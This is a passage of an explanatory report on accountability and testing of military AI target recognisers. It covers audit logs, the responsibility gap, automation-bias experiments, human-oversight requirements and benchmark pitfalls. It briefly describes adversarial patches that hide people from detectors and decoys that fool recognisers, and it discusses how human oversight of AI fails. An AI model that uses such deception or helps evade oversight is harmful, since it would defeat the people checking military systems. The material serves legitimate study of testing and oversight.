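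The Act lets people complain to an authority but gives them no right to compensation. They need other laws for that, such as the EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. The directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

### The reconstruction test

Logs that look complete can still be useless, so an auditor can test them by taking one past output and checking whether an outsider can reconstruct what happened. Suppose a recogniser labelled a vehicle "launcher" at 14:32 on 3 March. Someone who wasn't there tries to recover five facts using only stored records.

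| Fact | What the outsider must find | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The hash of the model that ran, matching a version that testers approved | The log gives only the product name |
| Input | The original infrared image, with its time, place and sensor settings | The system kept only a compressed screenshot |
| Confidence | The score, the cut-off in force, and what the screen showed | Somebody changed the cut-off without recording the date |
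| Human action | What the operator and commander did, and when | The commander gave the order over an unrecorded radio channel |
| Responsible person | Who had authority over the decision, and who approved this version for this area | Four operators shared one login |

The outsider can then run the stored image through the stored model. If the label and score match the log within a tolerance fixed beforehand, the technical records are probably genuine.

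The auditor should choose the outputs at random rather than let the unit choose them. If an outsider can reconstruct all of 59 random outputs, the auditor can claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of all outputs cannot be reconstructed. But a sample of outputs will never include a launcher that the recogniser failed to label, so auditors should also start from events, such as a strike, a complaint or an enemy rocket attack, and work back to the images.

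Limited storage rarely justifies missing images. An infrared camera that records one 640 by 512 pixel image a second, at two bytes per pixel, produces about 2.4 gigabytes an hour before compression. Records are harder to preserve when a drone doesn't return, but the ground station can store everything it received, including what the operator saw. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. The outsider may need a security clearance, but doesn't have to belong to the chain of command that ordered the strike.

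The investigation of the Uber crash in Tempe would nearly have passed this test. The NTSB recovered how the software's classification of the pedestrian changed, to a tenth of a second, and a camera inside the car had filmed the operator. The weakest point was identifying who was responsible, because Uber had no dedicated safety manager.

Even a perfect reconstruction only makes it possible to ask somebody for an explanation. The auditor should therefore also check, for several past incidents, who asked for one, what answer they got and what changed. If ten reports of mislabelled lorries all end with "noted", nobody was held to account, even though the records were excellent.

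### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers argue that the last row of the test should name no one for certain machines, because no one is responsible for the harm they cause. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the usual view that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can foresee and control it. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it follows, so its maker can no longer predict what it will do and its operator can't correct every step. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to blame either of them.

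Robert Sparrow applied this reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow argued that a just war requires that somebody can be responsible for the deaths of civilians. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and they can't foresee every choice it will make. The commander doesn't control a weapon that picks its own targets. Punishing the machine would be meaningless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

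How far this applies to a target recogniser depends on what people still do. The European Defence Agency's annex describes five levels of autonomy for weapons. At the lowest three, a person selects or approves each target. At level 4, the program attacks while a person supervises and can abort, and at level 5 it attacks without further human involvement. Sparrow's argument concerns the top of this scale, but it also applies to some extent lower down if approval becomes a formality. Matthias wrote about machines that keep learning. Most approved recognisers stay fixed between updates, but nobody can predict a fixed network's output for every new image.

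One reply relies on command responsibility, the doctrine in international criminal law that can hold commanders responsible for crimes by their forces that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. By analogy, a commander who keeps using a recogniser after repeated reports of mislabelled lorries is responsible for that choice, even if nobody could have predicted the next error. The analogy is imperfect because the doctrine concerns crimes by human subordinates, and a machine can't commit a crime. The argument also doesn't cover a commander who had no warning.

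Another reply is that states are responsible under international law for violations by their armed forces, whether or not a court convicts any individual. Diego Mauri's chapter "Killer Pays" in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (Schraagen, 2024) discusses this liability. Civil courts treat companies in a similar way. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* uses as an example, the airline suggested that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it gave. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and made the airline pay. Victims of a foreign army have a harder time getting compensation, because states are generally immune from such claims in other countries' courts. The lorry driver's family may have to rely on the state that fired to compensate them voluntarily.

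A third approach is to design people's roles so that no gap in accountability opens. Before anyone uses the system, each foreseeable decision gets an owner with enough authority, information and time to make it. In *Trust or Bust*, Cools and Maathuis (2024) reviewed 45 studies of autonomous weapons and warned that without clear accountability mechanisms the result could be "organised irresponsibility". They also found that attempts to turn the law of war into software had mostly failed, so these decisions still need human owners. Champagne and Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior person could accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon in advance. That person would at least control the important decision of whether to deploy the weapon, although accepting responsibility this way may look like volunteering to be a scapegoat.

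These replies don't defeat Matthias's argument about blame. An unforeseeable error by a well-tested system may be nobody's fault, as some deaths in surgery are nobody's fault. But somebody can still be accountable for the error, with a duty to explain it, correct it and compensate the victims, without having done anything wrong. The gap argument is therefore most useful as a reason not to put a system into service unless somebody with real authority will accept these duties.

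### When the wrong person takes the blame

A record that names a responsible person can still be misleading. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examined the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447. She argued that in complex automated systems, the nearest human operator can take the blame for an accident despite having had little control over it. In her analogy, the operator can protect the technology and its makers much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

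The Tempe crash fits this description in part. In 2019, prosecutors said they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator was at fault for being distracted, but other people had chosen the braking delay and the one-person crew. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter soon after the crash, which gave them some redress but didn't make the people behind those choices explain them in court.

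An auditor can look for this problem by comparing each person's responsibility with their control. Could the person see the error, did they have time to react, and were they allowed to stop? If a commander expects 100 nominations per shift and the operator has seconds for each, the commander should answer for the quota. (Whether operators can catch errors even with more time is a separate question, which experiments on human oversight address.)

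### Who does the checking?

For most uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act, including recruitment and critical infrastructure, providers assess their own systems. The rules for biometric systems are stricter, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. Their providers can choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or, where available, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Most of the standards are still unfinished, so few of these providers could choose self-assessment today. Medical devices and other regulated products follow the procedure in their own sector's law.

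There is a reasonable case for self-assessment if an authority exists that can inspect the product later and fine the company, since the developer knows the system best and qualified outsiders are scarce. But by 17 June 2026, only nine member states had designated both of the authorities the Act requires, and six had designated none, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue for independent certification. Buyers can't tell a careful company from one that merely uses the same language, so companies aren't rewarded for being careful. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73 per cent expected companies with stronger responsible-AI practices to be more successful, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Voluntary openness doesn't solve this, because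 a company that publishes its system's weaknesses helps competitors and people who want to sue it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates to cover results in actual use, since a test before release only shows how the system performed at that time.

A certificate is weak evidence if the certifier can't see what it needs to assess. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified its quality system. PIP knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that, under the law at the time, notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine devices. Newer rules for medical devices require unannounced audits at least once every five years. Under the AI Act, a provider that needs a notified body can usually choose it, so a strict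 assessor may lose customers to a lenient one.

In 2026, large AI companies negotiated access with outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluation group, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and it gives its other evaluators less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes agreements with four outside assessors, who publish independently within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

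Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitment is voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before the standards are set.

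A defence ministry can set stricter terms in its contracts. It can pay the auditor itself, forbid the supplier to dismiss the auditor, allow unannounced visits, and require a public summary that leaves out military secrets. It should also guarantee the auditor access to the raw logs, because an auditor who sees only the cases the supplier has selected can't carry out the reconstruction test.

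## Does human oversight make up for machine errors?

Many approvals and safety ratings, including the Airbus recogniser's low assurance level, depend on a person catching the machine's mistakes. Testers can measure how often operators do this. Experiments show that people catch many mistakes, but that a wrong label on the screen can make them judge worse than they would without the machine.

### The error rate of a person and a machine together

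Suppose a recogniser labels a share p of vehicles wrongly. The operator accepts a share a of the wrong labels and rejects a share r of the right ones. If rejecting a wrong label corrects it, the error rate of the two together is

p · a + (1 − p) · r.

The operator's catch rate is 1 − a. The table follows 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them mislabelled, past two operators. The numbers are invented.

| | Careful operator | Hurried operator |
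|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong labels accepted, out of 50 | 5 | 25 |
| Right labels rejected, out of 950 | 19 (2%) | 19 (2%) |
| Total errors | 24 | 44 |

Without review there would be 50 errors, so the hurried operator reduces the total by only six. If that operator rejected 3 per cent of the right labels instead of 2, the total would be about 54, more than the machine makes alone.

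A buyer can't infer the catch rate from how well operators do on their own, because smoke and camouflage make vehicles harder for both the operator and the recogniser to identify. Suppose each, working alone, gets 5 per cent of vehicles wrong. If their errors were independent, the operator would catch 95 per cent of the recogniser's wrong labels. But if a tenth of the vehicles are hard to see, and each gets 41 per cent of those wrong and 1 per cent of the rest, the catch rate drops to about 66 per cent, even if nothing else links their errors.

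Lack of time lowers the catch rate further. If a proper check takes two minutes, one operator can check 30 labels an hour. If the recogniser produces 60 an hour and the operator accepts the other 30 unchecked, a catch rate of 90 per cent falls to 45 per cent.

### Calibrated trust

The European Defence Agency's annex on human factors defines calibrated trust as trust that matches a system's actual trustworthiness. Testers can measure it by observing how operators respond when the system's advice is right and when it is wrong.

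| | Machine is right | Machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | Correct use | Automation bias |
| Operator rejects | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

Operators have contributed to deaths both by trusting a system that was wrong and by rejecting one that was right. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile units, used to relying on automated settings, killed three people after the system misidentified aircraft. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite error in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

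Testers need both rates, because an operator who rejects everything never accepts a wrong label. They should also record the operator's own answer before showing the machine's. Otherwise they can't tell whether the operator trusted the label or had already reached the same conclusion.

### What experiments have found

Wrong advice can mislead people about cases they would easily get right alone. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI system gave wrong advice on one type of image. Unaided participants got 4 per cent of those images wrong. Participants with the AI's advice got 35 per cent wrong, or 32 per cent if the researchers had warned them that the AI could err.

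Experts also miss machine errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) with AI suggestions. When the suggested rating was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8 per cent of the images correctly and very experienced ones 45.5 per cent, both below the hurried operator's catch rate.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found that AI can improve experts' average accuracy and still mislead them on important decisions. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Their average error fell from about 14 to 12 percentage points. But a common method of DNA sequencing requires at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so it matters most whether experts place a sample on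 the correct side of that threshold. After wrong advice, they changed 38 of the 560 judgements from the correct side to the wrong one, and after right advice they corrected 29. Some of these judgements might have changed anyway, since no group repeated the task without AI.

Half of the estimates had a ten-second limit. It didn't make such errors more frequent, but it made them larger, at 28 percentage points from the truth instead of 19. For numerical estimates like these, researchers often measure reliance as the weight of advice:

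W = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. On a variant of this measure, the experts averaged 0.51, so they moved about halfway towards the AI's figure. They moved towards it whether the AI's figure was better or worse than their own, which is a sign of poor calibration.

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a military task. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, right or wrong at random, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst. They could change their answer, and did so 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience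 of AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most.

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little knowledge of AI tend to rely on it too much. The evidence for this is weaker than the sample size suggests. Switching answers can correct a mistake as well as cause one. Also, only about a quarter of the participants scored above 0.31 on the study's 0-to-1 scale of AI background, so the falling end of the curve, at higher scores, depends on relatively few people.

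In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only rounds in which participants could check the answer from the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task.

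This is encouraging, but military training may not explain the difference, because the cadets also took the test three years later and knew more about AI. The result also doesn't mean that they caught 92 per cent of the AI's errors, since a cadet whose first answer was already wrong had no need to switch. The two groups scored similarly on a questionnaire about trust in AI, 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for civilians, so their answers would not have predicted how they used it.

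Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is probably far too high, because it seems to count people who kept a right answer as having rejected the advice. The number of trials in the analysis is close to the expected number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice matched the participant's first answer.

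People deferred much more in a harder task. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. Participants then recalled how one image had been marked and decided whether to fire a missile at that place. A robot gave them random advice. When it disagreed with their identification, they reversed it 58 per cent of the time in one experiment with 135 people and 67 per cent in a second with 423. Their accuracy in these cases fell to 54 and 41 per cent, compared with 72 and 65 per cent for first answers overall. Less confident participants changed their answers more often.

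Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task did not resemble real targeting. Participants also got no feedback that could have shown them the advice was worthless. Operators in war may lack such feedback too if nobody inspects the strike site afterwards.

A human adviser can sway people's judgement about as often as a machine can. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked with a robot or human adviser for three months, then weighed soldiers' lives against civilians'. After hearing the adviser's recommendation, 49 per cent of those with a robot and 48 per cent of those with a human changed their judgement. A second human reviewer may therefore add little protection if they hear the first reviewer's opinion before forming their own.

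Some studies find little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. Motivated experts may well be better at resisting bad advice, although the radiologists' results show that expertise alone isn't enough.

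Laboratory results could also be too optimistic. In the aircraft and drone experiments the advice was wrong about half the time, which gives people reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found more automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate. A more accurate recogniser could therefore lead to more uncaught errors. For example, if a machine produces 50 wrong labels and the operator catches 90 per cent of them, 5 remain. If an improved machine produces only 20 but the operator becomes less watchful and catches 60 per cent, 8 remain.

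### A trial that measured outcomes

Researchers can compare the results of whole teams with and without AI instead of estimating catch rates. A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard or AI-supported breast screening (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI helped radiologists find suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan. One radiologist read about 90 per cent of these scans, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

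| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% (95% interval 76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |

The detection figures in the first row come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which reports an increase of 29 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 9 to 51 per cent. AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

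Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings, or within two years of the last one. They are an important check because some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have harmed anyone. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, only that, with the usual confidence, it didn't raise them by more than 20 per cent, the limit the researchers set beforehand.

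The team can do well even if radiologists catch AI errors as poorly as they did in the experiment, because the AI may rarely be wrong in ordinary screening and some scans still get a second reader. The trial measured the net effect of good and bad advice. Its result applies to one way of dividing the work in one country, so a hospital that removed the second reader altogether would need new evidence.

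Researchers running a similar trial of target recognition would need to know what each vehicle really was. In Sweden, later diagnoses revealed many of the missed cancers. Researchers can learn the vehicles' true identities from military exercises, but often not from combat.

### Turning oversight into requirements

"A human reviews each target" is only a principle, because it sets no standard for the review. A buyer could make it testable with requirements like these, where the numbers are illustrative.

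| Subject | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | The operator examines each proposed target for at least 60 seconds before approving it | Times in the system's logs |
| Information | The operator enters their own label before seeing the machine's, and rejecting takes no more steps than accepting | Inspection of the screen, and a comparison of first and final answers |
| Workload | Each operator receives at most 20 proposals an hour, and the rest wait or go to someone else | Logs from the busiest hours |
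| Catch rate | Operators catch at least 90 per cent of planted wrong labels and reject at most 2 per cent of right ones | Exercises with known answers |

An operator can wait out a minimum time without checking the AI's output, and a minimum time is impractical for defence against a missile that will arrive in 30 seconds. Asking for the operator's own label first follows Holbrook and colleagues' proposal for a period of deliberation before the AI gives its advice. The rule about equal steps reflects an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which participants corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra effort.

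More information on the screen isn't always better. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. In a US Army experiment by Graybeal and others, visual cues helped soldiers find threats, but cues that pointed slightly to one side of the threat hindered them. The European Defence Agency suggests showing the operator how likely the system is to succeed in the current conditions, such as heavy dust.

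The catch rate matters most, because it measures what the other three requirements are meant to achieve. If an operator catches all 29 planted errors, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the operator's catch rate is above 90 per cent. If they allow one miss, they need 46 planted errors. The planted errors should resemble the recogniser's real mistakes, and they should be rare, or operators will be more alert than usual. If 2 per cent of labels are wrong, a test with 29 errors needs 1,450 labels, which would take more than 70 hours at 20 labels an hour. Pooling several operators' results would save time but could hide a weak operator.

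### "Meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment"?

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The Act does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. In the cell experiment, the warning barely reduced errors while people were using the AI, which suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard.

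The Act excludes purely military systems, for which the type of oversight depends on the weapon's autonomy.

| Human role | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Selects or approves each target | No attack |
| On the loop | Watches and can abort | The attack goes ahead |
| Out of the loop | Activates the weapon, then can't intervene | The attack goes ahead |

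An operator on the loop has to notice an error without a prompt and act before the weapon hits. The West Point experiment tested only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they failed to act when the system raised no alarm, so it offers no evidence about this task.

Many governments and campaign groups want international law to require "meaningful human control" over weapons. Their best argument is that a person who can't examine the target, question the system's label for it or stop the attack isn't really deciding to use force, even if they press the button. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that automation bias erodes a user's ability to control a system meaningfully.

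The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording distinguishes good judgement from control over each shot. An operator who approves every target in two seconds has control but exercises little judgement. A commander can exercise judgement without approving each shot by carefully choosing where, when and against what a missile-defence system may fire. Balis and O'Neill also consider insisting on meaningful human control inadequate now that AI is spreading through military command. They argue that more oversight of the technology won't prevent misuse, and want armed forces to change their training and organisation instead.

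"Appropriate" leaves the armed force that wants the weapon to decide how much judgement is enough, and "meaningful" has no agreed test. Where an operator approves each of a recogniser's targets, the same requirements on time, workload and catch rate could support either standard. States already agree on part of this, and by October 2024 nearly 60 had endorsed a political declaration that calls for training to reduce automation bias.

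The two standards are harder to reconcile for a weapon that nobody can recall. The European Defence Agency describes an armed drone whose operator confirms an enemy vehicle as the target shortly before jamming cuts the link. The drone then steers itself, and the operator can't abort. Its software can't tell friend from foe, because both sides use similar equipment. The agency concludes that people must exercise control beforehand, through rules of engagement and instructions for what the drone does when it loses the link. Meaningful control would then require evidence that no civilians or friendly forces were likely to enter the area the drone could reach after losing contact.

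## How is military target recognition tested?

Testers count how many real targets a recognition system finds and how many other objects it reports as targets. The system's usefulness often depends on the second count, because real targets are usually rare. Armed forces then test the recogniser inside a complete weapon or drone, with its operators. Under the rules for these tests, each programme sets most of its own pass marks.

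### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose a drone examines 10,000 objects, and 50 of them are missile launchers. The recogniser finds 90 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of the other objects for launchers. Its alerts then cover 45 launchers and about 100 barns, lorries and rocks, so fewer than a third of them are right.

If π is the share of objects that are targets, d the detection probability and f the false alarm rate, then

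precision = π · d / (π · d + (1 − π) · f).

| Detection probability | False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 45 | about 100 | 31% |
| 100% | 1% | 50 | about 100 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 45 | about 10 | 82% |
| 80% | 0.05% | 40 | about 5 | 89% |

Finding every launcher barely improves precision, while cutting false alarms to a tenth of their number raises it to 82 per cent. Alerts in the last row are the most likely to be correct, but ten launchers are missed instead of five, which a unit within range of them may not accept.

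To claim a false alarm rate below 0.05 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, testers must show the recogniser about 5,990 independent non-targets and get no false alarms. These should include lorries, cranes and farm machinery from the area of operations, because almost any recogniser can avoid false alarms on bare sand.

The rate also depends on what counts as an object. A developer can lower it by counting more patches of empty ground as objects, even if the number of false alarms stays the same. Radar engineers therefore often report false alarms per square kilometre, which doesn't depend on how the software divides up the image. If the drone in the example searched 200 square kilometres, it produced 0.5 false alarms per square kilometre.

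### Operating conditions

In the 1990s, researchers in MSTAR, an American radar programme, grouped the things that change a target's image by whether they come from the target, the sensor or the environment. Keydel, Lee and Moore described the scheme in *MSTAR Extended Operating Conditions* (1996).

| Group | What can change |
|---|---|
| Target | Version of the vehicle, turret angle, open hatches, extra fuel drums, damage, camouflage |
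| Sensor | Viewing angle, distance, resolution, noise, radar frequency |
| Environment | Type of ground, snow, trees, earth walls, other vehicles parked nearby |

Under standard operating conditions, the test images closely resemble the training images, while under extended operating conditions they differ in a way the tester has chosen and recorded. Changing one condition at a time shows what causes a loss of performance.

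Conditions can also interact. A turned turret may not affect recognition in the open but ruin it under trees. Four conditions with three settings each give 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings at least once. This technique, called combinatorial testing, is good at finding combinations that cause failures. It can't show how often the recogniser fails in each one, because that takes hundreds of trials.

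### What the MSTAR scores measured

The MSTAR programme's public images of military vehicles became the standard test for radar recognition. The usual version has ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured carriers, a bulldozer and a truck. Researchers train a classifier on images taken with the radar pointed down at 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees.

Scores are high when the angle differs by only two degrees. In *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images* (2016), Chen, Wang and colleagues reported an accuracy of 99.1 per cent. When they tested a network on images taken at 30 degrees, accuracy fell to 96.1 per cent, which means the error rate more than quadrupled, from 0.9 to 3.9 per cent. The harder test also had only four types of vehicle, so the network had fewer wrong answers to choose from.

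Some of the success at standard conditions came from the background in the images rather than the vehicles. The radar recorded each type of vehicle on its own patch of ground, and the same patch could appear in both the training and the test images. Schumacher and Schiller showed in *Non-cooperative Target Identification of Battlefield Targets* (2005) that a classifier could use this background to identify the vehicles. A classifier that had learned to recognize these patches would lose that advantage on images recorded elsewhere.

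Testers can easily check for this by blanking out the vehicle in every test image and running the classifier again. With ten equally common types, guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. A score far above that means the classifier can identify the type from the ground, or from the vehicle's shadow if it is still in the picture. The better remedy is to record every type of vehicle on several kinds of ground, which takes more flying time.

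MSTAR's standard test also leaves out most of what a recogniser has to do on patrol. Each image is a small square with a vehicle in the middle, so the test measures how well the classifier names vehicles but not how well it finds them. The classifier must pick one of ten names, whatever the image shows. A score of 99 per cent therefore doesn't measure false alarms on open ground, which dominate the calculation when targets are rare.

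### The data sets that followed

Armies often need to recognise vehicles that they can't get access to photograph. One option is to simulate the radar images from 3D models. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's SAMPLE data set, from 2019, pairs simulated images with real ones of the same vehicles at matching angles. In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (2021), Inkawhich and colleagues trained networks only on the simulated images and reached more than 95 per cent accuracy on the real ones, after considerable work to stop the networks learning quirks of the simulation. This is encouraging, but the real images come from the MSTAR collection, so the result doesn't show that simulation prepares a recogniser for different terrain.

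*ATRNet-STAR* (2025), from a Chinese team, is the most direct successor to MSTAR. It has more than 190,000 radar images, about ten times as many as MSTAR, showing 40 types of vehicle in varied scenes. The team compared 15 methods in seven experimental settings, some of which separate the training and test images by scene, viewing angle or radar band. A buyer can learn more from such a comparison than from a small gain in accuracy on MSTAR. Because the vehicles are civilian, the data set can be used to test whether a method works in new scenes, but not whether it recognises a particular launcher.

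### Decoys and deliberate deception

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) includes decoys, jamming and other enemy countermeasures among the causes of failure, alongside coding errors and human mistakes. A supplier therefore can't excuse a strike on an inflatable decoy launcher by arguing that the software worked normally.

Decoys matter most for systems that otherwise perform well. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, the enemy from the earlier example also deploys 50 dummy launchers, and the recogniser mistakes 60 per cent of them for real ones.

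| False alarm rate on ordinary objects | True alerts | False alerts from ordinary objects | False alerts from decoys | Precision without decoys | Precision with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | about 100 | 30 | 31% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 45 | about 10 | 30 | 82% | 53% |

Decoys hardly change the first recogniser's precision because it was already wrong so often without them, but they reduce the second's by more than a third. Testers should report results with and without decoys separately, because an overall average depends on how many decoys they set out.

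Deception can also hide real targets. In *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé measured how a patterned patch affected a detector of people. With the patch, the detector found only about a quarter of the people it had found without it. With a patch of random noise, it still found nearly nine-tenths of them. Such tests need this kind of control because covering part of any object makes it a little harder to detect. The study used an old detector and ordinary photographs of people, so its result can't be applied to tanks in infrared or radar images. A ministry has to measure the effect on its own system, and may have good reason to keep the figure secret.

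### Which American rules apply to a recogniser?

Three sets of documents govern testing in the US Department of Defense. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons with autonomous functions. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems. Live-fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. Two guidebooks from 2025, one on AI-enabled systems and one on autonomous systems, advise on developmental testing, the earlier engineering tests that check a design against its specification.

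The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover a recogniser on an unarmed surveillance drone, even if the recogniser's labels lead an artillery unit to fire. The manual still applies if the department buys the drone through its normal acquisition system.

For an armed system, the rules depend on who selects the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, though its recogniser may find, track and rank the candidates. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

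The definition of a target group matters for recognisers because they identify targets by class. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. An operator who tells a drone to attack any launcher it finds in a valley has selected a type of target rather than a specific group, so the drone is acting as an autonomous weapon.

The boundary is less clear in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive doesn't specify whether the swarm may search for the tanks one by one, or whether doing so counts as selecting new targets. A recogniser can't determine from a tank's model whether it belonged to the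 original formation.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks by targeting objects, not people. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

The senior review may have had little practical effect in its early years. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019, seven years after the directive was first issued, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The department may not have been building any weapons of the kind the review covers, or it may have classified them all as something else. The testing duties don't depend on the review, since they also cover semi-autonomous weapons.

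### What must testers measure, and who does it?

The manual asks for measurements at three levels: the model alone, the model inside the complete system, and the system with its users.

| Level | Examples of what testers examine |
|---|---|
| Model | Accuracy, precision, recall, and resistance to inputs that an enemy has manipulated |
| Complete system | Whether the model still works on the real hardware, how it interacts with other components, and what its errors lead to |
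| System and users | Response time, workload, unintended actions, and whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react to it |

The test plan must also explain how the programme will derive further metrics that suit its mission. For a recogniser, these should include false alarms per square kilometre and the share of decoys rejected, since the manual doesn't explicitly require either.

The manual's strictest rules concern data. Developers and testers share the ordinary test set, but the manual also requires an independent one that testers must not show to developers. This set must contain no items from the other data sets, represent real operations, and include both familiar and unfamiliar examples. It should also grow over time.

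An independent test set would expose a classifier that had learned to rely on the ground in MSTAR's images, but only if the test images came from other places. The manual forbids the training and test sets from sharing images but not locations, so a tester could comply by putting one photograph of a parked tank in each set. The manual also suggests measuring how similar the two sets are, which would give a tester a reason to object to such a split.

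The programme manager, who runs the acquisition, must get testers access to the training data and the model. A working group that includes AI specialists helps choose the metrics. Each service's operational test agency plans and runs the operational tests and holds back the independent data with the help of a "trusted agent". The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves test plans for major programmes and others on an oversight list, and evaluates whether the testing was good enough.

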